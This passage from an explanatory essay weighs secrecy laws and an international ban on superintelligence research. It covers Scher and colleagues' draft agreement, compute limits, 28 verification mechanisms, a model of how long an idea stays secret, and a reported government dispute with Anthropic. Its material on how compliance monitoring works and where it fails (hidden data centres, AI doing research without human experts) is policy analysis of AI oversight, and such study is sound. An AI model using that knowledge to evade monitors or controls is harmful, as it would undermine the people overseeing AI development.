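Officials could also offer to rule on ideas in advance, but they could predict the saving no better than the student can unless the government ran the large experiment for her. A narrow list of named techniques would give her a clear answer, but only about techniques officials had already thought of, and foreign developers would learn from the list which ones to try.

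### Banning the research itself

Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until developers could do so safely. They cite the born-secret rule as a precedent, but their agreement goes further than secrecy. It would ban some research entirely, to keep anyone from having dangerous ideas that secrecy would leave with whoever holds them.

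Their main reason is that limits on computing power become less effective as AI methods improve. The draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and any unmonitored group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. If methods kept improving threefold a year, a single chip could do the work of those 16 in about two and a half years. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it were possible.

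The ban would cover methods that "dramatically reduce the computational resources" needed for superintelligence, ways to train AI across scattered computers, and better AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

"Dramatically" is even vaguer than "tenfold". To compensate, the draft creates an international office that would answer researchers' questions, revise the categories, and decide which work to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. This would give researchers more help than Jerome Luntz and Martin Hellman got when they asked officials what to avoid and received no useful answer. Predicting the effects of research would still be difficult, though. In his 2026 paper on checking compliance, Scher leaves it to others to define what the ban covers and acknowledges that the later effects of research are hard to foresee.

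That paper lists 28 possible mechanisms. Known AI developers might have to accept resident auditors, automated checks of their code and a review of papers before publication. To find secret projects, governments would rely mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and spying. Scher thinks hidden data centres would be the hardest problem, especially once AI systems can do research without human experts.

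He guesses that a ban would cut the effort devoted to frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. In the survival model, the cheap idea from the previous section, with 60 rival groups, has a half-life of 2.6 months. If leaks stayed the same but rediscovery fell to 10% of its old rate, the half-life would rise to 1.4 years, and at 1% it would be three years, both longer than any company could achieve through better security.

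The gain depends on both governments enforcing the ban on their own developers even while each suspects the other of cheating. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### What secrecy would cost

Secrecy would make it harder for independent researchers to find faults in AI systems, because they would not know how companies had trained the models. A law could exempt safety research, but officials would probably struggle, as MIRI did, to tell which safety ideas would also make AI more powerful.

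The nuclear agency's work with Anthropic shows that people with secret knowledge can help make a model safer. The government could similarly give some outside researchers security clearances. But these researchers could not publish what they found, so other scientists would have to take their conclusions on trust, as they once did with the design of DES.

Scher and colleagues would reply that a halt gives safety researchers more time. That is a reasonable defence of secrecy during a halt, but not of a secret race, in which the government would keep building more powerful systems while fewer people could examine them.

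Foreign researchers would bear much of the burden. Export law generally treats permanent residents like citizens, but it can exclude students and staff on temporary visas. A government may have good reasons to keep some people away from a secret, but excluding those who already know it may lead them to take it abroad. The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen lost his American security clearance in 1950, left for China in 1955, and later led its missile programme.

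Officials could also use secrecy to punish a company or hide a mistake. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic sued, alleging retaliation. The export order came three months later, only ten days after President Trump set up a voluntary system for vetting new models.

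The timing does not prove that the order was retaliation, and the reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards is a plausible alternative explanation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the order. Outsiders therefore had little basis for judging why it was issued.

A secrecy law for ideas would be easier to abuse. Anthropic's customers noticed immediately when it switched off its models, but a researcher ordered to hide an algorithm could not tell the public what she was hiding, and might struggle to show that the order was unreasonable.

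Anthropic's response suggests a partial remedy. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*, the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a legal process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. If the government ordered an idea kept secret, such a process could include written reasons, an expiry date and a quick hearing before a judge. The hearing might have to be private, and the judge would have to use conflicting expert predictions to decide how dangerous an untested method was, much as Warren did in 1979.
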